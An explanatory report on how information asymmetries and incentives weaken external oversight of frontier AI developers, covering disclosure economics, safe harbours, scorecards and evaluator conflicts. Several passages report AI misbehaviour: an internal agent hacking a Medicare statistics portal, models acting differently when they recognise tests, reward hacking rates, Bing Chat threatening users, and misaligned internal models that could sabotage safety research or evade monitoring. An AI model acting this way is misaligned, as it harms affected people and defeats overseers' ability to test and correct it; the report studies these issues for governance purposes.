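# How information and incentive failures shape external oversight of AI developers

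## Who checks AI developers, and what can go wrong with the checking?

External oversight of AI developers is the work that people outside an AI company do to learn how risky its models are and to get the company to act on what they learn. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost everything an overseer needs to know originates inside these companies: test results, incidents, safeguards and their failures, training methods, and how staff use a model before the public can. This report calls all of it "safety information".

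Drug makers, banks and aircraft builders also know more about their products than the officials who license them, and economists have studied the resulting problems for decades. Much of that work applies to AI, but some of it relies on assumptions about markets that do not hold for a handful of very large developers.

### The parties

A developer builds a model, tests it and decides whether to release it. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the company that tests the model or its safeguards, as the UK government's AI Security Institute does. Embedded evaluators do the same from inside the company, with continuing access to its staff and internal systems. An auditor has the narrower job of checking the company's practices and claims against a stated standard. A regulator is a public body with legal power over the company, which may include the power to demand documents, impose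 fines or block a release, depending on the country.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurers and customers can also push developers toward caution, insurers by charging careless firms more and customers by writing safety conditions into their purchases. Customers already have some influence. Large firms hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot gauge the risk, and some suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover whatever the customer loses) to keep selling to them. Insurers face more difficulty because they cannot easily see how a model fails, the law on who pays is unsettled, and so many businesses build on the same few models that one fault could bring claims from many of them at once.

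The last group is the affected public, including people who never bought or used the model that harms them. They have no contract with the developer and usually no way to ask it anything, so they depend on everyone else on the list.

### The path of one worrying test result

Suppose that a few weeks before a new model's release, a researcher at a frontier developer finds that in 3 of 50 trials the model gave real help with a step in making a dangerous pathogen. Several people have to pass this result on before any regulator can act on it.

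A company that never commissions the biology test has no result to report, and *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers can have reasons to avoid learning about risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the research for governments, reports that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on them, so a dangerous ability may go undetected until release even if the company tests for it.

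After getting the result, the researcher has to decide that 3 in 50 is a signal and not noise, and then persuade a manager whose schedule depends on the release date. If the manager doesn't pass the result on, the researcher can go outside the company, and some jurisdictions protect employees who do. If the manager does, senior staff judge whether it crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework, which states what the developer will do as its models grow more dangerous. They may conclude that the risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have no established way to check that conclusion before release. The result can therefore stay inside the company even if nobody meant to hide it.

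An external evaluator might find the same thing independently. Anderljung and colleagues list the decisions a developer can use to prevent that: who evaluates, who pays, which questions are in scope, how much access the evaluator gets, and what happens to the findings. Control of access alone is enough to block an evaluation. A developer that controls reporting can let the evaluator find the pathogen result and still keep it from anyone who could act on it. Auditors offered little further protection as of February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of the safety frameworks.

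Even a result that reaches the regulator can lead to no action. Someone there has to read the message, understand what 3 in 50 means and have a legal power that fits the case.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates several of these handovers in a 2026 Australian case, which involved an incident rather than a test score. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending without the safeguards typical of public models. The agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing test and training runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. On 10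 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address that takes tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

So 83 days passed between the breach and the email. For most of the first 54, OpenAI itself seems not to have known about the breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company told the Australians that it learnt of the breach in a review that followed revelations about its agents hacking another company, Hugging Face. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and Australia did not. The news then took nine more days to get from a shared inbox to people who could make policy. Better monitoring would shorten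 only the first of these three delays. The second calls for a duty to report, and the third for a properly staffed channel.

Services Australia first appears in the timeline with that email, which suggests that the agency might not have learned of the breach without it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the response "was not good enough" and that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. On 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). That was 144 days after the breach, and legislation could follow in 2027.

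### Some terms from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a developer sells access to an image model and the buyer uses it to make intimate pictures of a stranger, the harm falls on the stranger, not on the developer or the buyer.

Some made-up figures show why this affects safety spending. Say that another $10 million of testing would prevent $30 million of expected harm, and that only $4 million of that harm would ever come back to the company as lost sales, damages and bad press. Society gains $20 million from the testing and the company loses $6 million by paying for it. Investors and insurers do not automatically close the gap. Tomei and colleagues write the value of an AI investment to a market actor as

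RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) measures how widely the return may vary, and λ stands for how much the actor dislikes that variation. E(X) is a private return. The $4 million is in it, and the other $26 million is not unless a law or a contract puts it there.

Asymmetric information means that one party to a dealing knows something relevant that the other does not. This may be a hidden fact, as when a developer knows how its model scored on an internal test and a hospital buying the model does not. It may also be a hidden action, as when a regulator reading a safety report cannot tell whether the testers worked for three months or three days.

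The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when you cannot fully see what they know or do. A regulator who relies on a developer's staff to test for bioweapons risk has this problem with the developer. (The "agent" in the phrase is whoever does the work on another's behalf, and has nothing to do with AI agents.)

A price taker is a firm too small for its output to affect the market price. If a small company rents out a freely downloadable model that dozens of others also rent out, it has to charge roughly what they charge. Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A frontier developer whose model is clearly the best at programming can charge well above the cost of answering one more request and still keep most of its customers.

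### What the textbook model assumes

In the textbook model of a competitive market, many small, price-taking firms sell products that buyers regard as interchangeable. New firms can enter freely, buyers and sellers know everything relevant about the product, and there are no externalities. Under these assumptions, the market reaches an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off, so a government has no efficiency reason to intervene.

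Frontier AI violates most of the assumptions of a perfectly competitive market. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Few newcomers can pay that. The models also differ enough for customers to have favourites, so the leading developers have room to set their prices. Buyers cannot inspect what they are buying, and bystanders bear part of the harm. The developers' pricing power matters because the usual formula for taxing a harmful product assumes that sellers take the market price as given.

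A company may still have reasons to be careful when the model fails. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described three such incentives and asked how well each would work for AI. Market forces reward safety if customers can recognise a safer product and will pay more for it, and if a bad failure damages the company's reputation. Liability law makes the company pay people it has harmed. Regulation sets requirements in advance. If markets worked well and everyone had perfect information about expected harm, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in product safety.

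For AI, Askell and colleagues expected each incentive to be weaker than in older industries. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor plan when the harm may be irreversible. Liability works poorly when harm is diffuse or too large for any company or insurer to cover. Regulators who cannot assess a system may be too strict or too lax. Competition weakens these incentives further, because a company that cuts its testing gains ground on its rivals and gives them a reason to cut theirs. This argument assumes that being first is an advantage, though they concede that late movers often do better. To get a worst case, they also assume that companies seek only profit, which they say they do not find plausible.

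### Three classes of failure

The ways in which checking fails fall into three classes: outsiders do not know, those who know gain by silence, and silence goes unpunished.

The best documented of these problems is that outsiders lack information developers have. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues find that much of this stays undisclosed. The training data alone can matter, since filtering it can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Outside researchers cannot afford to repeat the work, and the companies have internal models more capable than any the public can use. But nobody, including the developers, can yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, or give a robust, quantified assurance that it will avoid a particular harm.

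The clearest evidence that companies stay silent when they gain from it comes from other industries. For about fifty years, tobacco companies concealed data showing that their products were harmful. Anderljung and colleagues use this precedent to argue that AI developers will face similar temptations. Outside checkers can also gain from silence. Enron's auditors missed its fraud partly because they had reasons not to criticise the company. A developer also has legitimate reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting trade secrets or making a model harder to attack, and an outsider usually cannot tell which reasons explain its silence.

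Developers can withhold information without penalty when nobody can detect it or no rule forbids it. Responsibility for an AI harm is spread over the developer, the firms that build applications on the model, and the users. Tracing the harm to a design choice is difficult, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the lack of full public information about companies' risk management makes it harder. A developer that discloses little is therefore also harder to sue. Developers have kept some of their voluntary commitments but not others. The European Union and California now require certain reports by law.

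These failures reinforce one another. A fine for concealment does little to deter a company if no outsider can discover what it concealed. Inspectors with broad access will still learn little if the company has deliberately avoided running the relevant test.

### Is AI an ordinary case?

One objection is that AI is not a special case. Cars, drugs and chemicals also harm bystanders, and AI's externalities may be larger without being different in kind. And if AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale some researchers fear, its developers would suffer along with everyone else, so a rational and fully informed developer would not want to race toward one. On this view, the remaining problem is that nobody can predict what wide deployment will do over decades, which would call for research rather than the tax that would suit an externality.

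The comparison with other industries mostly holds up. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, AI is an ordinary industry at an early stage that still lacks these institutions.

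The step about catastrophe is weaker. Executives who would suffer in a disaster too still weigh only their own loss against their own gain, leaving out everyone else's loss. They may also expect a rival to go ahead regardless. A company could then release a system it considers worse than nothing, a possibility that Askell and colleagues mention, because it thinks the rival's would be worse still. The developer also survives many harms, as it did the Medicare breach. That breach supports the point about ignorance for the weeks before OpenAI's review caught it, but counts against that point for at least the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about it.

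Three kinds of evidence would help settle the matter. The first is the share of AI-related losses that developers end up paying, compared with the share that drug or aircraft makers pay. If the shares are similar, the externality is ordinary. The second is how developers' private risk estimates compare with their published ones. A match would suggest that developers are as ignorant of the risks as the public, while consistently worse private estimates would suggest that they are withholding what they know. The third is whether testing periods shrink when a competitor is close to release, as the race argument predicts. Outsiders could get some of the loss figures from court records, but the private estimates and testing schedules are in the developers' own files.

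## Why do developers not reveal, or not look for, evidence against themselves?

Under certain conditions, companies would publish even unflattering test results without being legally required to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument, known as unraveling, in 1981. Frontier developers do not behave as it predicts, and examining each condition helps explain why.

### How silence unravels

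Suppose three developers have models that score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test that everyone trusts. Each developer knows its own score. Buyers know the three scores but not which developer has which, and they pay each developer an amount equal to the score they expect it to have. A developer can withhold its score but cannot lie about it, assuming that something, such as a fine for false reporting, deters lying.

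If all three keep quiet, buyers expect the average and pay each of them 60. The developer that scored 90 can do better by publishing. Once it has, buyers know that a silent developer scored either 60 or 30, so they pay a silent developer 45. The developer that scored 60 therefore publishes too. Only the developer that scored 30 is still silent, so buyers know its score whether it publishes or not.

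This reasoning holds whether or not firms can set prices. Nobody controls the price in Milgrom's version, while the informed seller sets it in Grossman's, so frontier developers' pricing power does not by itself explain why they don't disclose.

Developers will all disclose their scores only if disclosure is cheap. Suppose three developers score 90, 60 and 30, and buyers pay what they expect a developer's score to be. Publishing costs 20, which covers staff time, legal review and the value of what rivals learn. The developer with 90 still publishes, because it keeps 70 and would get 60 if everyone stayed quiet. The developer with 60 would keep only 40 by publishing, so it stays quiet, as does the developer with 30. Buyers can't tell these two apart and pay each 45, the average of their scores, which is 15 too little for the better one and 15 too much for the other.

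The result also depends on what buyers expect. If they were already convinced that only the worst developer stays silent, they would pay a silent developer 30, and the developer with 60 would publish because it would keep 40 after the cost of 20. That cost therefore allows two stable outcomes, and a market that starts from general silence ends up in the less informative one. Large customers could in principle move it to the more informative one by treating every missing score as the lowest possible score.

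### When silence pays

In the example, buyers know that every developer has a score. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985. Suppose that each developer has a result with probability q, that scores of 90, 60 and 30 are equally likely, that publishing is free again, and that a developer without a result cannot prove that it has none. If only developers with a 30 hide their result, buyers will pay this much for silence:

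P = [(1 − q) × 60 + (q/3) × 30] / [(1 − q) + q/3]

The numerator adds the value of developers that have not tested, who are worth 60 on average, to the value of those hiding a 30. The denominator is the share of developers that stay silent. If q is 0.5, a silent developer earns P = 52.5, so a developer with a 60 still publishes, but one with a 30 earns 22.5 more by staying silent. If q is 0.9, P falls to 37.5. Developers gain less from hiding a bad result when buyers are more confident that a test took place. A rule that only required developers to state which tests they had run would therefore weaken the incentive to hide results.

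Buyers of Chinese models mostly lack even that information. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch. A buyer cannot tell whether the other 826 failed a test, passed one or were never tested. Beijing's binding rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers of frontier models to evaluate dangerous capabilities or publish the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do publish reports on such tests.

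Buyers also have to be able to compare scores. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who has chosen a chart on which one particular model has the lower lifetime cost. If developers choose their own safety tests, each can publish a high score on some test, and a buyer has no way to know which missing result matters.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, ran leading models through the same 17 benchmarks, and the results show how much the choice of test can matter. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward hacking rate of 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Two other Google models did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material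 that the model reads, and attackers succeeded against the better one only 2.3% of the time. Google could look excellent if it published only the prompt injection results for those two models. Most public safety data still comes from developers' own tests, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier developers rarely report results on shared benchmarks for responsible AI.

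Some buyers don't notice that a score is missing. If half of a silent developer's customers think about safety only when shown a score and pay 60 by default, while the other half draw the right conclusion and pay 30, a developer with a score of 30 earns an average of 45 per customer by staying silent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on how much they tell the public and found that those selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest. This is consistent with business customers asking more questions than consumers do, though 13 companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

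The argument so far assumes that buyers pay for safety because they would suffer from the lack of it. But a firm that uses a model to draft invoices gets the same service whether or not the model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Suppose buyers would bear only a tenth of the harm that the score measures, so that scores of 90, 60 and 30 are worth 9, 6 and 3 to them. If all three developers stay silent, each gets the average, 6. Even if publishing cost only 5, a quarter of the earlier figure, the best developer would get 9 and keep 4, so none of them publishes. Making buyers more attentive would not help, because they are not the people who need the information.

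### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law could simply require developers to publish what they know. But developers also decide how much to know.

In the earlier market, buyers think there is an even chance that a developer has a result, and they pay 52.5 when it stays silent. If a developer that has not yet tested may hide bad news, testing will get it 90, 60 or 52.5. The average is 67.5, which is 15 more than it would get without testing. If every developer must instead publish any result it has, silence can only mean that there was no test, and buyers pay 60. A developer that tests will then get 90, 60 or 30, which also averages 60. The test is now worth nothing to the developer, so it will not run the test if doing so costs anything.

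*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models the trade-off between getting companies to disclose risks and getting them to look for risks. If the amount of information companies have is fixed, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use what they learn. But companies acquire more information when they are allowed to withhold bad news, and this effect can be strong enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society.

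The effect of disclosure rules depends on who must pay for harm. In a working paper with the same title, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) find that their results also hold under negligence, where a company pays only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, where the company pays however careful it was, the two disclosure rules have the same effect because the company bears the loss anyway and gains nothing by hiding the risk. This is of limited help with AI, because it depends on companies being able to pay in full and victims being able to show what harmed them.

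More testing is not always worthwhile. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes information that only provides foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is being sold. He concludes that sellers gather too much information when they are free to keep silent, and that they should have a duty to disclose. The example supports his conclusion, because the developer's gain of 15 from testing came at the expense of developers that had not tested and made no model safer.

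A developer has more reason to test if it can act on the result. Suppose a developer that finds that its model is worth 30 can raise the value to 60 with a repair that costs 10. Under a duty to disclose, testing now brings in 90, 60 or 50, an average of about 66.7, so the developer would pay up to 6.7 for the test. Society gains the same 6.7. The developer therefore has the right incentive to test under a duty to disclose, as long as buyers value the repair. But buyers have little reason to value a repair that protects only bystanders, as repairs for many of the most worrying capabilities do. For those capabilities, a duty to disclose should be combined with a duty to test.

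Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue for that combination in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They start from the point that companies already have a reason to avoid writing about dangers, because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand internal documents. They quote legal advice to companies that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may implicate the company when a lawsuit follows. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as precedent for companies losing in court because of what staff wrote internally about risks. A company that looks for problems and records them can therefore end up worse off than one that never looked.

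Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to document internal and third-party risk assessments, monitoring after release and serious incidents, among other things. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare one developer's documents with those of its peers, so sparse documentation would count against the company. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", for the "duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds". None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025 gave courts the power to make that comparison.

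The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model avoid testing because nobody requires it, whereas Casper and colleagues' rules would legally require it. The weak point is test quality, because a developer that fears the result can run the required biology test with few trials and unskilled prompting, then report the result accurately. A comparison with peers exposes this only if at least one peer tests seriously. Nobody has tested either argument on AI companies. One rests on a mathematical model, and the other on legal advice and a court case.

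### Safe harbours for reporting

A safe harbour is a legal promise that anyone who does a specified thing will not suffer a specified penalty for it. In AI policy, the term usually refers to protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues, for instance, want developers to document whether they protect people who test their models in good faith. A safe harbour could also protect a developer that reports on itself.

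Developers currently have little to gain from publishing reports on their own failures. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive and threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft patched the problem but never published an account of the technical and organisational choices behind it. Other researchers would have learned a lot from such an account, but it would not have improved Microsoft's public image.

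Whether a safe harbour helps depends on its terms. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw, and reporting it would cost $10 million in penalties and claims. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the flaw comes to light anyway and costs $30 million. Silence therefore costs $6 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. A safe harbour that halves the cost of reporting to $5 million would make reporting less expensive than silence. It would also make testing more attractive, because finding a flaw would cost the developer less.

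The safe harbour weakens deterrence. Without it, a flaw costs the developer $6 million on average, and with it, $5 million. That reduction may be worth accepting to find out about the flaw. But if the safe harbour forgave the whole $10 million, a developer could be as careless as it liked, as long as it reported the flaw afterwards. A sensible promise would therefore protect the act of reporting but leave the company liable for the harm. For example, a regulator might reduce its fine for a breach that the company reports promptly, while injured people could still sue.

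The promise also needs a deadline, or companies will wait to report until exposure is nearly certain. Under a three-day limit, OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case.

Developers may also worry that their reports will become evidence for stricter rules, a fear that no safe harbour can address. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that a democratic society should not need protection from information about what it consumes.

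### What developers publish

Three scorecards give a rough measure of how open the companies are. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split eight commitments that companies began making to the US government in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a point for each one that a company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wan and colleagues used 100 indicators, ranging from training data and water use to risk evaluations and whistleblower protection.

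| Scorecard | What it measures | Companies | Typical score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of kept commitments | 16 | 53% (mean) | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Content of safety frameworks | 12 | 18% (median) | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Wan and colleagues | Public information about company and model | 13 | 40.7 of 100 (mean) | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

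A low score does not always mean bad conduct. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences. Some signatories also develop few models themselves, so the promise hardly applies to them. Only one of the eight commitments included public reporting, and the White House had set up no way to monitor the rest. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had failed to act or had chosen to keep its actions private.

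Stelling and colleagues avoid this problem by grading what companies promise, although a company may not do what its framework says. They found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Aviation may be a harsh standard for such a young industry, but a company that adopted the strongest practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

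The law may now encourage developers to make vague promises, which are easier to keep. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had already weakened between versions without a clear explanation, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

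More recently, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review in July 2026 also found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. That same week, Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) described an index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which seven experts graded nine companies and found reversals on earlier red lines. Both articles may describe the same review, so they should not count as two findings.

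Wan and colleagues' index is the best known of the three and the easiest to misread. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, close to the 37 of its first edition in 2023. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced many of the indicators over the same year and made several harder to satisfy. They also added companies that had never taken part. Because of these changes, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised readers in October 2026, when the 2025 edition was still the latest, to treat the drop with care.

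Some of the decline is real, however, because some companies stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, though an unknown part of those losses comes from changes in the indicators.

The index also offers a loose test of unraveling. If buyers treated silence as bad news, companies scoring below IBM's 95 should feel pressure to disclose more. Yet the five companies in the sample that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all score in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. That fits a market in which people notice the lowest-ranked company but don't pay more for products from the highest-ranked one.

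On safety, most developers now publish some results of risk evaluations but leave out the detail that would let anyone check them. Wan and colleagues found that companies often said little about their methods, and that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

Outsiders see the least when a company uses a model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as writing the code that trains the next model. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could tamper with safety research or insert weaknesses into the company's code before the public knew the model existed. California requires developers to provide regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, and the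 European Union's code of practice calls for a description of how the company has used the model in development, but neither specifies what to include.

Charnock and colleagues propose questions for AI companies under four headings. The capabilities questions ask how an internal model compares with the public ones and what share of the company's internal computing it uses. The usage questions ask how long the model works without human steering and how much of its work on training is reviewed by a person. Those on safety mitigations ask what monitoring is in place and whether anyone has tried to defeat it. The governance questions ask who has access, which uses the company forbids and what it does when it sees worrying behaviour. Companies would also provide benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Nobody has yet scored companies against the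 proposed list.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have reasons to keep information back that do not depend on having anything embarrassing to hide.

The most familiar reason for not revealing evidence is to protect trade secrets. A developer building a leading model pays to learn things, such as which training methods work, that rivals could use for free once they were public. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) are generally sceptical of secrecy, but in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* they accept that exposing such knowledge can discourage innovation. Disclosure may also do harm beyond the company. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power toward internal AI research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own.

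The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy. An attacker who reads that a model helped with a particular step in making a pathogen learns which step to ask about. An exact description of the safeguards would help attackers get round them, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model might use it in the same way. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue for openness but concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder. The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than for most software. A software company can often fix a bug before the details come out, but an AI developer may have no quick way to remove biological knowledge from a model, and it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights are public.

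Keeping test questions secret also protects the test's validity. If a developer publishes the questions, they may end up in the training data of later models, deliberately or by accident, and those models may then score well because they have memorized the answers.

These reasons go beyond self-interest. A full public account could harm the public by helping attackers, speeding up rivals and invalidating the test, so even a conscientious developer with excellent results might publish very little.

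But a developer with terrible results would give the same explanation. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which companies that make or use algorithms act partly on the public's behalf and can use secrecy to hide poor work. They propose that if a system showed suspicious patterns of error, the law would presume that more disclosure was due, and the company would have to argue otherwise. Such patterns can be published without revealing how the system works. They have in mind systems that judge people, such as loan applicants, and the errors of such systems are fairly easy to count. There is no obvious equivalent for a model's ability to help with weapons, although a count of safeguard failures might work.

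Hall and colleagues respond to the misuse objection with lessons from computer security. Someone else may still find a hidden flaw, and a company that relies mainly on secrecy may feel safer than it is. Security researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately, then publishes after a delay that leaves time for a fix. The delay answers much of the objection wherever a fix exists.

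Developers have good reason to keep test questions private, since publishing them could spoil the test. But that doesn't justify their decision to also withhold how much the test overlaps with the training data, which outsiders need to know to judge whether the model had seen the questions before.

### Who should see what

Most of these objections are to telling everyone everything at once. Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of detail, sometimes at different times. Casper and colleagues' split between redacted and complete documents is a simple version. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators, or to trusted third parties bound by confidentiality. For instance, a developer could report its internal computing as a normalised figure. It could also tell regulators immediately how a new model relates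 to earlier ones, and tell the public after a short delay. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, and concluded that progress in AI risk modelling would depend partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure".

Under a tiered system, different groups would get different amounts of detail about the test in which a model gave real help toward a pathogen in 3 of 50 trials. The public might learn that the developer ran a biology test before release and which threshold in its safety framework the result reached. An external evaluator would see the method and the transcripts, and the regulator would see everything, including the step the model helped with. The public would learn little, but it would know whether a test took place. That matters because doubt about this let a developer with a 30 sell for 52.5 in the earlier example.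 Developers could also share results with rivals, though that raises separate problems.

Tiers move much of the work to the regulator. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that disclosure rules can require information that nobody can collect, and that agencies need technical expertise to identify what matters and verify it. Without staff who have that expertise, an agency may learn nothing even from a complete disclosure.

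If the developer decides what to redact from each tier, it can move an awkward result out of public view and call it a security risk. Cofone and Strandburg would make the company justify what it withholds, but that requires a regulator or court that can read the unredacted version and is willing to overrule the company.

Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator that is alarmed by what it reads. They argue that developers should welcome the regulator's alarm because they can then deal with a dangerous practice before it causes an incident. But a developer that expects this alarm to delay its next release may prefer not to document the practice.

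## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

A developer that would rather not document a dangerous practice may still have to let an outsider look for it. In most industries, the inspected company hires and pays that outsider. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Their two-year trial among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat is the best evidence that this arrangement distorts reports and that a different one distorts them less.

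### How a client can influence a report

A developer's choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators would estimate a model's rate of dangerous answers at 2%, 5% and 8%, because they differ in how well they prompt it. A developer that knows their methods can hire the first, and the public will see only the 2% estimate.

Fees matter if the client can pay more for a favorable report or refuse to pay for an unfavorable one. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit-rating agencies that required clients to pay upfront. A client could no longer withhold payment after a disappointing rating, but it could still choose the agency.

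An evaluator that hopes to be rehired could lose future fees as well as its current one, and an evaluator that also sells the developer advice could lose that income too. The United States used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and later the Dodd-Frank Act to restrict the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit, but it did not stop companies from keeping the same auditor year after year. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator spoke in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but the requirement was not adopted.

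An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even without a contract with the developer. If the evaluator's staff or funders own shares in the developer, a damaging report costs them money.

The prospect of a job at a developer can influence someone who has never taken its money, because a critic who hopes to be hired may soften a judgment without noticing. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim compares AI companies' hiring of outside experts with the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee. Median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. The companies also offer access to unreleased models that no university can match.

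### When candour pays

Suppose that a developer's future business is worth $5 million to an evaluator. The evaluator has found something serious, and reporting it would lower its chance of keeping the client by 40 percentage points. Candour therefore costs it $2 million on average. If it leaves the finding out, there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes the omission. Candour pays only if

q × L > d × V

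where q is the chance of exposure, L is what exposure would cost the evaluator, d is the fall in the chance of keeping the client, and V is the value of the client's future business. With these figures, 0.1 × L has to exceed $2 million, so exposure must cost the evaluator more than $20 million. That is four times what the client is worth.

Consulting work makes this worse. If the evaluator also expects to earn $10 million from advising the developer, V rises to $15 million and exposure has to cost more than $60 million. The formula measures only the financial incentive not to report a problem. It leaves out honesty and professional pride, which lead many people to report what they find even when they lose money by doing so.

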